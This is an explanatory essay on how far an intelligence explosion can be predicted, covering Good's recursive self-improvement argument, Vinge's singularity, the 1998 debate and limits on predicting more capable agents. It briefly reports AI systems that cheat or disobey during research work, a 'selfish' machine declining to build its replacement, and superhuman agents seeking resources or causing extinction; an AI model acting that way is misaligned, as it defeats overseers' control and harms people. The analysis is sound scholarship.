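# How far an intelligence explosion can be predicted

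## What is an intelligence explosion, and what could one predict about it?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that progress speeds up sharply, and advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good used the phrase for what he thought would follow once a machine could design machines better than people can. The process behind it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design their successors, which then help more with designing the next ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies that term both to a program that improves its own files and to a system that helps build an entirely new one, no matter how much of the work people still do.

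Part of this loop is already running. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, run experiments and propose research ideas, while people still direct the work and step in when a system cheats, disobeys or cannot finish. They judge that the gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

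Claims about an intelligence explosion are forecasts. Some writers predict dates and growth curves, while others hold that prediction becomes impossible once machines outthink people. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a forecaster may be able to predict some features of an explosion but not others.

### Good's argument

Good's reasoning fills one short paragraph. He begins with a definition: an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He then skips some steps. With those steps included, the argument runs like this:

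1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
3. So it is better than any person at designing machines, and it can design a better machine than people can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine can design one better than itself.
5. The new machine stands where its maker stood and can design a better one in turn. The step repeats.
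6. If each machine does what it is able to do, the result is a line of successors that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The first three lines are Good's. The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the fourth in *The Singularity* (2010), and Ord remarks that the repetition in the fifth is only implicit in Good. The argument concerns what happens if someone builds the first machine, and it includes no premise that anyone will.

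Line 3 is open to doubt, because a machine could be a better designer than its makers only in being faster or cheaper, and still face the same limits on what it can design. Similarly, a locksmith who opens ordinary locks faster than her peers may be unable to open one that defeats them. Chalmers considers the link between intelligence and design ability the most crucial assumption in the argument. He calls it the proportionality thesis, which holds that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems are not better designers, or because returns diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to only a 5 per cent gain in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on.

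How far the machines improve depends on whether the gains shrink. If the gains stay at 10 per cent, the forty-ninth step takes the machines past a hundred times the starting level, which Chalmers gives as an example of superintelligence. If the gains start at 10 per cent and halve each time, the machines keep improving for ever but never get more than about 21 per cent above the starting level. Line 5 is true in both cases, since every machine designs a better one.

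Chalmers replies that the thesis need only hold for one type of system that people can build, over a limited number of steps (he suggests a hundred). That is fair, but whether it does hold is an empirical question about returns over that range, and Good's premises have no bearing on it.

The argument also includes no timescale. Forty-nine generations would take about four years if each took a month, and nearly five centuries if each took ten years. Later versions of the idea often add a claim about speed. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic, describes a "singularity hypothesis" on which the intelligence of artificial agents grows at a rapidly accelerating rate and quickly exceeds that of their creators by orders of magnitude. Someone could accept all six lines above and still reject that hypothesis.

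It is also unclear what 10 per cent more intelligence would mean. Chalmers concedes that for any scale on which the argument works there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails, so the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by far greater intelligence. He also offers a version that doesn't depend on general intelligence. It requires only some capacity, such as programming ability, that enables systems with more of it to build systems with still more. This version fits the loop of 2026 better than Good's does, because a machine's skill at AI research can feed back into AI research before the machine beats people at everything.

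### What there is to predict

Good's argument is about whether an explosion would happen, given a suitable machine, but a forecaster will want to know much more. Good gave his views on most of the rest in the 1965 paper, whose best-known lines are collected on organism.earth, and in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962).

| Feature | Question | What Good forecast |
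|---|---|---|
| Whether | Does an explosion happen at all? | "Unquestionably", once the machine exists, though a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement |
| When | In what year does it begin? | 1978, "for what it is worth"; in 1965, more probably than not before the century's end |
| How fast | How much quicker is progress than before? | Far faster than any science had ever moved, with giant strides every month in fields such as medicine |
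| How far | Does a ceiling stop it, and where? | "Odds on" that there is no ceiling |
| By what designs | On what principles do the successors work? | Vast artificial neural circuitry for the first machine; no guess for later ones |
| With what results | What does it do to people and societies? | The end of disease, then overpopulation and unemployment; a society transformed "in an unimaginable way" |

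His confidence varies widely from row to row. He was confident enough to bet on the ceiling but offered the date only tentatively. He declined to forecast the later designs, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The dates he gave have passed. His guess of neural circuitry was a good one, in that the leading AI systems of 2026 are artificial neural networks.

We can predict some features of an event much more confidently than others, as a chemical explosion shows. An engineer who knows the mass and composition of a charge can calculate how much energy it will release, which is roughly four megajoules for a kilogram of TNT, and can look up how fast the detonation will travel through it. She can rely on the energy figure even though she cannot predict where each fragment of the casing will land. That depends on small flaws in the metal that nobody has measured, so two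 charges built to the same design will scatter their fragments differently. If the charge is old and unstable, she may also not know when it will go off, or whether it will.

The comparison shows only that some features of an event can be easier to predict than others. It gives no reason to think that speed or ceiling will be the easy ones for AI. The engineer can rely on well-understood chemistry and a long history of test firings, whereas nobody has yet observed an intelligence explosion.

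Some of the six questions are also less technical than they sound. Chalmers qualifies his conclusions with the phrase "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, whether through disaster, lack of inclination or deliberate prevention. Good's selfish machine, for example, lacks the inclination. A forecast of whether an explosion happens therefore combines a claim about returns to research with a claim about what people and machines will choose to do. The second claim is hard to forecast because a government that believes the forecast may act to make it false.

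An intelligence explosion's speed also doesn't determine its ceiling. Progress could be very quick and stop at a modest level, or be slow and continue with no limit in sight. Nor do speed and ceiling determine the results. Chalmers points out that people care about specific capacities, such as doing science, making weapons or bringing about peace, and that an explosion increases these only as far as they rise along with the capacity that is improving itself. He finds that link easier to believe for science than for happiness. Chan and colleagues add that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulation applies. An editor of the volume in which Good's 1962 essay appeared had made a similar point in a note at its end, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even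 a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them.

How well one can forecast the results also depends on how much detail one wants. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which Will MacAskill co-wrote, names kinds of development that a period of AI-accelerated research might bring, among them new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and digital beings worthy of moral consideration. Such a forecast can be right even if nobody knows which weapons will be developed or who will run the autocracies. Muehlhauser and Salamon are less specific in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They argue separately for a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and for a good chance that an explosion would follow it. They make the results depend on control, saying only that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value and a controlled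 one could bring enormous benefits. Good's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make also has a condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Quotations of his paragraph usually omit this condition, but the fuller text that Gizmodo printed includes it.

### Singularity as a horizon and as infinity

Much of the writing on this subject uses the ambiguous word "singularity". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge later popularized the term. By the time of Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, it had at least nine meanings. Chalmers uses one of them, Good's mechanism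 itself. Two others matter for prediction, and people regularly confuse them.

One sense is a prediction horizon, a point beyond which a forecaster's methods do no better than guessing. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) mainly uses this sense and places the horizon at the arrival of superhuman intelligence. The horizon is relative to the forecaster, so two forecasters with different methods could have different horizons.

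The other is a finite-time singularity, in which a growth equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Chalmers gives a simple example. Suppose a machine slightly above human level takes two years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and that each successor needs the same amount of thinking to repeat the improvement. Since each one thinks twice as fast as the last, the generations take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, which adds up to four years. On these assumptions, there will be infinitely many generations within four years, and both speed and intelligence will pass every finite level.

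Nobody has to believe that this would happen. Chalmers notes that it would violate the laws of physics. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. He writes that they expect the equation to stop matching reality at some earlier point, perhaps because growth levels off, though it may still have described much of the growth before then well. Sandberg complains that the shared word "singularity" has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical, when few if any of its proponents find the infinite version plausible.

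A finite-time singularity does not imply a prediction horizon. In the four-year example, a forecaster who trusts the assumptions can calculate exactly how fast the machines will be after three years and eleven months. A prediction horizon also does not require infinite growth, because a single machine somewhat more capable than any person, with no successors, might do things that nobody could have foreseen. Neither the steepness of growth nor whether it stays finite is therefore evidence for or against Vinge's claim.

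### Unpredicted and unpredictable

A person who calls a feature of an intelligence explosion unpredictable may mean only that nobody has predicted it well so far. The necessary measurements or theory are missing, but someone could supply them. Whether a shortage of computing power would stop an explosion seems unpredictable in this sense. Chan and colleagues explain that it depends on whether research experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. Their evidence is mixed, and they ask for more data, which AI companies could collect.

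A stronger claim is that people cannot predict the feature however hard they try, although a more capable predictor could. Good's remark about later designs is an example, since a machine able to devise the principles behind those designs could presumably foresee at least some of them, and he could not. People can predict more as their tools improve. A good enough scan of the casing would let the engineer say more about her fragments, and a forecaster with an AI system may see further than one without.

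The strongest claim is that no predictor, however capable, could know the answer before the event. The standard example from physics is the decay of a single radioactive atom. On the usual reading of quantum theory, nothing in the world beforehand determines when it will decay. The average over many atoms is still very predictable. Half the atoms in a gram of radium-226 will decay within about 1,600 years, and anyone can plan around that without knowing which ones.

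These claims call for different responses. If data are missing, the remedy is to gather them. If only a more capable predictor could foresee the outcome, people must either do without a forecast or rely on a machine whose reasoning they may not be able to check. If no predictor could foresee it, more forecasting would not help, and any precaution has to work without a forecast.

A failed forecast does not show which of these situations the forecaster was in. Good's prediction of 1978 was wrong, perhaps because he lacked facts about how hard the problem was, because no one could have grasped those facts in 1962, or because the date depended on later accidents that no predictor could have foreseen.

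## Why did Vinge think the future beyond superhuman intelligence could not be foreseen?

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a novelist, and his claim about prediction draws on a problem that science fiction writers had met in their work. He told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that the idea came to him on a scientific panel in 1982. He thought that if anyone ever built a machine as intelligent as a person, things would very soon be very different, and that what followed would be "in some sense unknowable" because people would no longer supply the creative impetus. He published the idea in a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry prints the main passage of that piece and his recollection from *Locus*.

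In *Omni* he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, a transition that nobody can see into. He thought it already troubled science fiction writers, who could not extrapolate to a realistic interstellar future. A writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough that the world stayed intelligible. The obstacle was therefore superhuman intelligence rather than distance in time.

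Vinge developed the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In a slightly reworded version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he describes the singularity as a point where people must discard their old models. He says science fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place their most extreme fantasies millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Von Neumann had also spoken of an essential singularity, but Vinge takes him to have meant ordinary technical progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge thinks, such progress would only give people a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

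### The argument step by step

Vinge does not list the steps of his argument, but one can piece them together from the writers' problem and his remark about the creative impetus. A novelist who writes about a brilliant general has to think of the general's plan. If she can't think of a brilliant one, she can only tell the reader that it was brilliant. A forecaster predicting what a government or a company will do next has a similar task. She asks what the people in charge are likely to think of, and she can often answer because she could have thought of it herself. Both the novelist and the forecaster rely on being about as intelligent as the people they describe.

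Suppose that machines more intelligent than any person make the inventions and the important decisions. To predict what they will do, the forecaster would have to come up with ideas that are beyond her, much as she would have to play as well as a chess champion to foresee the champion's every move. Her model of events was based on people making the important choices, so it fails once machines make them.

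The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that superhuman minds would drive events in every part of life the forecaster cares about. The second is that forecasting always works by reproducing the agents' thoughts, which is false. An insurer can predict roughly how many customers will die next year without knowing what any of them is thinking. So the argument shows that one method of forecasting fails, and novelists depend on that method more than almost anyone.

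The way in which the machines are more intelligent also matters. Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a person's that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for something more profoundly different, though he admits that he finds it hard to say what. He argues that speed alone does not amount to strong superhumanity, and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

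A forecaster would fail to predict a faster mind and a deeper one for different reasons. At a million times human speed, a figure Vinge uses, a machine does almost two years of human thinking in one minute. A person could follow that reasoning given two years, but she would finish too late to predict what the machine would do. She might never be able to follow the reasoning of a deeper mind.

### What Vinge predicted anyway

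Vinge also makes many forecasts in the 1993 essay. He names four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. Before the event, he expects automation to replace higher and higher levels of work until there is true technological unemployment. He also expects even radical ideas to spread and become commonplace quickly. He thinks developers will have hardware substantially more powerful than the brain before they have the software, because developing the software will involve many false starts.

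Vinge describes what people would see if he were wrong. If brains were far more powerful than most experts thought, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. People would have some very powerful machines but no intelligence explosion.

These forecasts are consistent with his argument. They cover the years before superhuman intelligence, when people still make the discoveries, and the argument gives no reason to doubt the old models for that period. Vinge can therefore have opinions about whether and when the event happens, and about how the first superhuman minds come about.

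Some of his other forecasts cover the period after the event. He expects progress to become much faster. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can simulate outcomes in their heads and reject bad ideas, while natural selection has to try each design in the world. Machines that ran such simulations much faster would speed up progress again, and might create still more intelligent machines in even less time. He also expects strongly superhuman minds to exchange information far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He names human extinction as one possible result. He has "only analogies" for the situation a month or two after the event, and the one he offers is the rise of humankind.

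Vinge makes predictions about the time after superhuman intelligence, so his essay is consistent only if just some features of an explosion are unforeseeable. People might be able to estimate its speed roughly without being able to foresee the later designs or most of the results. Vinge says little about any upper limit on the explosion, except that developments people had placed a million years away would probably happen within the next century.

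Vinge also expects the triggering event to surprise people, perhaps including the researchers who cause it. He imagines them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they were just tweaking some parameters. This is consistent with his list of warning signs, because those signs build up over years and people could not use them to predict the day. The surprise has a different source from the one in his main argument, because no superhuman mind exists yet when the researchers make their small change. They do not know how their own system will respond to an adjustment, which is a gap in engineering knowledge that better tests or a better theory might reduce.

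### The discussion of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea properly. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and a two-week open debate followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology.

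Vinge began his replies by reducing his view to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that it would yield progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is much milder than his 1983 comparison to a black hole. He still liked the word "singularity" as a metaphor for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one.

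The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to making unpredictability part of the definition. He pointed out that calling the later world unpredictable means claiming both that people know little about it and that they cannot find out more. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, since they could not anticipate the effects of their actions. Bostrom thought some things were predictable. If several superintelligences competed, economic reasoning should explain part of their behaviour. And since people will build the first superintelligence, they can influence its values, and it will then use its great abilities to make the world fit those values. A forecaster could then list the few goals the builders are likely to choose and predict that the world will probably end up serving one of them.

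Such a forecast would leave a lot out. Bostrom himself noted that even if someone knew the goal was to maximize total pleasure, it might be hard to compute what the universe would have to look like to achieve it. The forecast also assumes the builders make no serious mistake and the machine ends up with the values they intended. Vinge agreed with Bostrom that the singularity was only one possible scenario, though he thought it was one of the more likely ones.

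Hanson objected mainly to the claim that people would understand superhuman minds no better than goldfish understand people. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't grasp anything abstract. Since people can grasp abstractions and have sciences of mind and computation, he thought they should be able to understand much about more capable minds. If that required new concepts, he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us.

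Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured a strong version of unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but have extraordinarily good intuition to draw on. He found such a creature fairly easy to imagine.

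But Hanson's argument is about understanding, and a forecast needs more than that. A student can follow a proof that she could never have found. Similarly, people might understand a superhuman machine's invention once the machine had explained it, even though they could not have predicted it. So Hanson gives good grounds for doubting that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible, but he does not refute much of the basis for Vinge's claim about foresight.

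A similar comparison came up in the email debate, with insects instead of goldfish. Hal Finney points out that insects do predict people in the ways that matter to insects (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). A butterfly that avoids large animals will also avoid people, some of whom would try to catch it, and lice and cockroaches have thrived by living with us. By analogy, people might foresee some simple facts about superhuman machines without knowing what the machines are thinking. This seems right, but the butterfly's success depends on people behaving like other large animals, and its instincts don't prepare it for insecticide. Its ancestors also had many generations of experience with large animals, while people have had none with superhuman machines.

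The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unpredictable" meant. He argued that people can predict something about an event whenever they have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. Nielsen thought that by this standard people can certainly make predictions about a world dominated by AI, if only by ruling things out. In 1982, physicists showed from long-established facts of quantum mechanics that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and a superhuman machine would face the same limit. He was less sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions.

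Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that are unattainable, so he accepted that we can know something about the world beyond the horizon. That knowledge is limited, because the laws of physics allow both very good and very bad futures for people.

Nielsen also challenged the assumption that superhuman minds would drive everything. He observed that people and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition of dominance. Machines might want a niche that people hardly use. They would then have little reason to dominate us, and human life elsewhere might remain as predictable as before. Vinge thought it plausible that people and machines could live side by side. He added that the most capable machines might prefer to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star, but that some second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck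 in our domains.

### How fast, and how soon

Several commentators were more troubled by Vinge's claims about speed. The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly from human-level AI, or that it would change the world in days or weeks. He argued that even very fast minds would have to wait for experimental results and work with slower partners.

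In *Singularity*, a post to the email list, Hanson (1998) came to see timing as the central issue. By then Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and Hanson found it hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that a billion more years of technical progress could produce a world we find very difficult to envision. Vinge, however, was suggesting that such a world would probably arrive within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

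Vinge again defended his view by comparing natural selection, human imagination and faster machine simulation. Hanson took this to mean that faster processors, whether brains or computers, produce faster progress. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney replied that computers might make a difference only above some threshold of computing power, which the world might not yet have reached. That could be true, but it makes the claim hard to test before the threshold is reached.

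Vinge thought the transition could be fast, which he called a "hard takeoff", or slower, a "soft takeoff". He told More that he hoped for a soft one because it would be so much safer. When asked to bet, he ranked a very hard takeoff as most likely, followed by no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of large systems. He had earlier told More that, in such a failure, the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each tenfold improvement in computers added the same fixed amount. He thought a move towards non-deterministic, biological methods of building software would be a sign that this was not happening.

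Hanson eventually gave up on defining the idea precisely. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans, and that Vinge's opinions about dates and speed were not part of the concept. Hanson meant this as a complaint, but the distinction is useful because someone can think Vinge was wrong about the speed and still accept his argument about foresight. A slow transition to superhuman minds would also put those minds in charge.

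Another participant, Michael Lorrey, argued that nobody would ever reach the singularity, because people who improved their own intelligence would see further ahead and it would keep receding like a horizon. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would experience it more as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from a chimpanzee to a human, and he wasn't sure that the person who saw further would still be the same person. He noted that an embryo grows into a child, but it would be odd to say that the embryo's horizon had moved. His claim is therefore about what people can foresee with their present minds.

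### Acceleration, explosion and horizon

Vinge's claim is often confused with two others. Sandberg sorts the main uses of "singularity" into accelerating change, intelligence explosion and prediction horizon, the last of which is Vinge's. He credits Bostrom with making this division in 1998. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also took part in the 1998 discussion, used it in a 2007 essay on the three major singularity schools.

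The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of accelerating change. As Sandberg summarizes his "law of accelerating returns", each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so progress grows exponentially. When one method, such as shrinking transistors, reaches its limit, another replaces it and the growth continues. A forecaster who believes this can extend the curve whether or not anyone builds a superhuman machine. Good's explosion needs such a machine, because the machine's skill at design keeps the process going. Vinge's horizon also needs superhuman minds, but it doesn't require smooth growth or a line of successor machines.

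One person can hold all three views, and Vinge came close in 1993. He based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware, said that Good had captured the essence of the runaway, and added the horizon, beyond which he thought the future could not be foreseen. Using "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion, as Chalmers does, is harmless as long as nobody assumes that an argument for the explosion also supports Vinge's horizon.

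The views can also conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends the trend in computer speed up to the arrival of superhuman machines and then for another twenty years. She can base the first part on what human engineers have done before, but for the second she has to assume something about what the machines will do. If nobody can know anything about that, her figure for the later years is worthless, and so is a rival's forecast that the trend will stop.

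Yudkowsky gave an example in 1998. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. He supposed that once computers of human ability did the research, the first doubling would take two years, the second one year and the third six months, and computing power would reach infinity after four years, as in Chalmers's example. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time, so more minds did not obviously mean faster doubling. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the example only to illustrate positive feedback. It is still a calculation about the years after human-level machines, so anyone who accepts it cannot also hold that those years are wholly unknowable.

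Vinge's claim doesn't conflict with Kurzweil's law if he means only that people will be unable to foresee the details. The law already omits details such as which method will replace the current one. A forecaster might predict how fast computers will be without knowing how they will work.

### A weak and a strong reading

On a weak reading of Vinge's claim, forecasters cannot predict the details of what follows superhuman intelligence, such as which inventions the machines will make, how their successors will work or what a particular machine will decide. They may still be right about broader matters, such as whether progress speeds up. On a strong reading, no forecast about the later period is better than a guess. Vinge's black hole analogy suggests the strong reading, but his two points of 1998 suggest the weak one, which he called the "mild form" of his claim and thought "still very credible".

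Vinge's argument supports only the weak reading. It shows that people cannot work out the particular thoughts of minds better than their own. The strong reading also requires that everything about the future depend on those thoughts, and Nielsen's uncopyable quantum states are a counterexample to that. The trouble science fiction writers had also supports only the weak reading, because stories are made of details. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the email debate, imagined people dissolving into a soup of shared thinking abilities. He suggested that no novelist could write about them, but that an economist might record only a modest rise in national output.

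Even on the weak reading, the details that forecasters can't predict could matter enormously. Whether people survive could depend on one machine's goals and the plans it comes up with to achieve them. Bostrom's method of prediction would help here only if the builders knew what values they had given the machine.

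## What can be predicted about an agent more capable than the predictor?

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment that Yudkowsky largely wrote, turns Vinge's point about better minds into a short proof. It uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. If a spectator could always predict Deep Blue's next move, she could play exactly as well as Deep Blue by always making the move she predicts it would make in her position. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, including the programmers who built it, must sometimes fail to predict its moves.

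In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) extends the argument from chess to all decisions. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions herself, and would therefore be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. He concludes that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict its specific actions, even if they know its final goals. He also makes a separate argument from theorems about computation. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that the amount of surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence.

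### What the proof rules out

The contradiction arises only if the person predicts every decision. Suppose the spectator predicts 95% of Deep Blue's moves. In a forty-move game, she would still have to choose about two moves herself, and one bad move can lose the game. She could therefore predict Deep Blue very well and still play much worse than it does. Many of a strong player's moves are also easy to predict. If an opponent captures its queen and it can safely capture the opponent's queen in return, it will almost certainly do so.

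The proof shows that some decisions will surprise us, but not how many or whether they will matter. It also doesn't rule out predictions about averages. A spectator might learn that a program opens with the same pawn in six games out of ten, though this would hardly help her play like it. Yampolskiy accepts that people may still use statistics to predict better than chance.

The argument also assumes that the predictor works unaided. With a copy of Deep Blue on a faster computer, the spectator could find out Deep Blue's moves in advance. She could also play as well as Deep Blue by following the copy's advice, so there is no contradiction. The argument doesn't apply where nobody can be more capable than an ordinary person. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy.

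### Predicting the result without the moves

Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game much better than the moves. Arbital calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty", after Vinge. As an agent becomes more capable, a forecaster becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome.

Chess ratings show how confident such a forecast can be. If one player's Elo rating is D points higher than her opponent's, her expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Her expected score is about 0.91 with a lead of 400 points and 0.99 with a lead of 800. A spectator who barely knows the rules can make these forecasts from the ratings, even though she can't predict either player's next move. But the ratings come from past games. A newly built machine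 has no such record, so a forecaster has to estimate its capability in some other way.

A forecast of the result doesn't have to be built from forecasts of the moves. Arbital shows this with an imaginary player named RandomBlue. The spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. Her expectations about the next move are then the same for both players, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, because RandomBlue will soon pick a bad move. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she concludes that the move is probably better than she realized, whereas she would conclude that the same move by RandomBlue was probably a blunder. Her forecast of the result depends on knowing how the player chooses its moves, which her list of probabilities leaves out.

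Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict whether he will turn left or right at any junction, but you can be confident that you will reach the airport. If he lived in another part of the city, he would make different turns, but you would still predict that you'd reach the airport.

A reader of the essay replied that this is unremarkable, since a thermostat behaves in the same way. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will switch on. The comparison is a good one, because the result is predictable when a system keeps adjusting its actions to bring it about, and even a very simple device can do this. Such a forecast can fail, as it would on a night too cold for the heater to keep the room at 20°C. A machine that designs its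 own successor would also have to rely on forecasts of this kind, because it could not work out everything a more capable successor would do.

### What the forecast depends on

You can predict that you will reach the airport only because you know that your friend wants to get you there, plans well enough to do it, and knows the city. More generally, the forecaster has to know the agent's goal, it has to be clear what counts as achieving it, and the agent has to be capable in the relevant domain.

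A forecast that an agent will succeed has a basis only if the agent is capable in the relevant domain. Kasparov's record at chess gives no reason to expect him to beat a strong player at Go. The task also has to be possible. Skill will not save a lone king from a competent opponent with a king and queen, or help anyone predict a fair coin toss.

A forecast that an agent will succeed may be true but uninformative if it is unclear what counts as success. The rules of chess sort every finished game into a win, a draw or a loss. Making the world better, by contrast, is Yampolskiy's example of a goal that people know only in abstract terms. If a very capable machine has this goal, a forecaster can predict that the world will become better by the machine's standard, but unless she knows what that standard is, her prediction rules out almost nothing.

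Uncertainty about an agent's goal limits prediction the most. Suppose our spectator knows that a chess program is 400 points stronger than its opponent, but thinks its owner is as likely to have set it to lose as to win. Its expected score is 0.91 if it is trying to win and zero if it is trying to lose, since it can resign. Her forecast is the average, about 0.45, close to what she would predict for two equal players. A stronger program wouldn't help her, because it would only be better at whichever it was trying to do. She can predict neither the moves nor the result. People would have the same problem with a successor whose goals they did not know, except that there would be many more than two possible goals.

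A forecaster might still be able to predict some of the means a more capable agent would use. In an example from Arbital, people find a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could infer that its makers were intelligent and wanted to move energy efficiently, without knowing what the energy was for. Similarly, an agent with almost any ambitious goal has a use for energy and materials, so a forecaster could expect it to seek them without knowing what the world would look like once it had used them.

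Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out mathematically how much an observer can learn about an agent's goals by watching it. They make the generous assumptions that the agent has a model of the world, that it always does what is best according to that model, and that the model is exactly right about the effects of the agent's decisions in the setting where people observe it. They then ask what an observer can conclude about the agent's choices in a new setting.

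Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Among the patients observed so far, treatment A helps 60 per cent and treatment B helps 40 per cent, and the AI has learned this correctly. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the world fit all the observations. In one, A would help 80 per cent of the new patients and B only 20 per cent. In the other, A would help 40 per cent and B 80 per cent. An observer cannot tell which model the AI has, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

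In this example, the observer knows the AI's goal. Bellot and colleagues show that if she assumes nothing about how its real goal relates to the one she has been measuring, she can infer nothing from its past behaviour about its choices in a new setting. Assuming that the AI's own idea of health agrees with the medical test at least 90 per cent of the time when the test indicates health narrows the range of possibilities, but in the example it still doesn't rule out either treatment. Observing an agent in more settings can also narrow the range. These results concern behaviour alone, so someone who could inspect the agent's internal workings might be able to predict more.

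A forecast based on an agent's goal also covers only that goal. You can predict that your friend will get you to the airport, but not whether he will run a red light on the way. This matters because, as Yampolskiy points out, there are endless ways to reach any desired state of the world, and most of them are undesirable.

### Efficiency and uncontainability

Forecasters often make claims about an agent's methods, such as how a machine running a factory would pursue its goal. One can test such a claim with the idea of efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you in a given domain if you can never systematically predict its real errors there.

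For beliefs, this means you can't predict whether the agent's estimates will be too high or too low. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but you should not expect to know that its estimate will be 10 per cent too high, because it could use the same reasoning to correct the estimate. Similarly, the prices of heavily traded shares are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say which ones will turn out to be too high next month.

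For actions, efficiency means that you can't name a strategy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it chooses. Suppose someone predicts that the machine in the factory will adopt plan X, and you notice that plan Y would get it more of what it wants. If the machine is efficient relative to you, you should not expect it to adopt X, but you should not be confident that it will adopt Y either, since it may have found something better than both. If it does adopt X, you have probably overlooked a flaw in Y or an advantage of X. You should expect the machine to do at least as well, by its own standards, as it would with the best plan you can think of.

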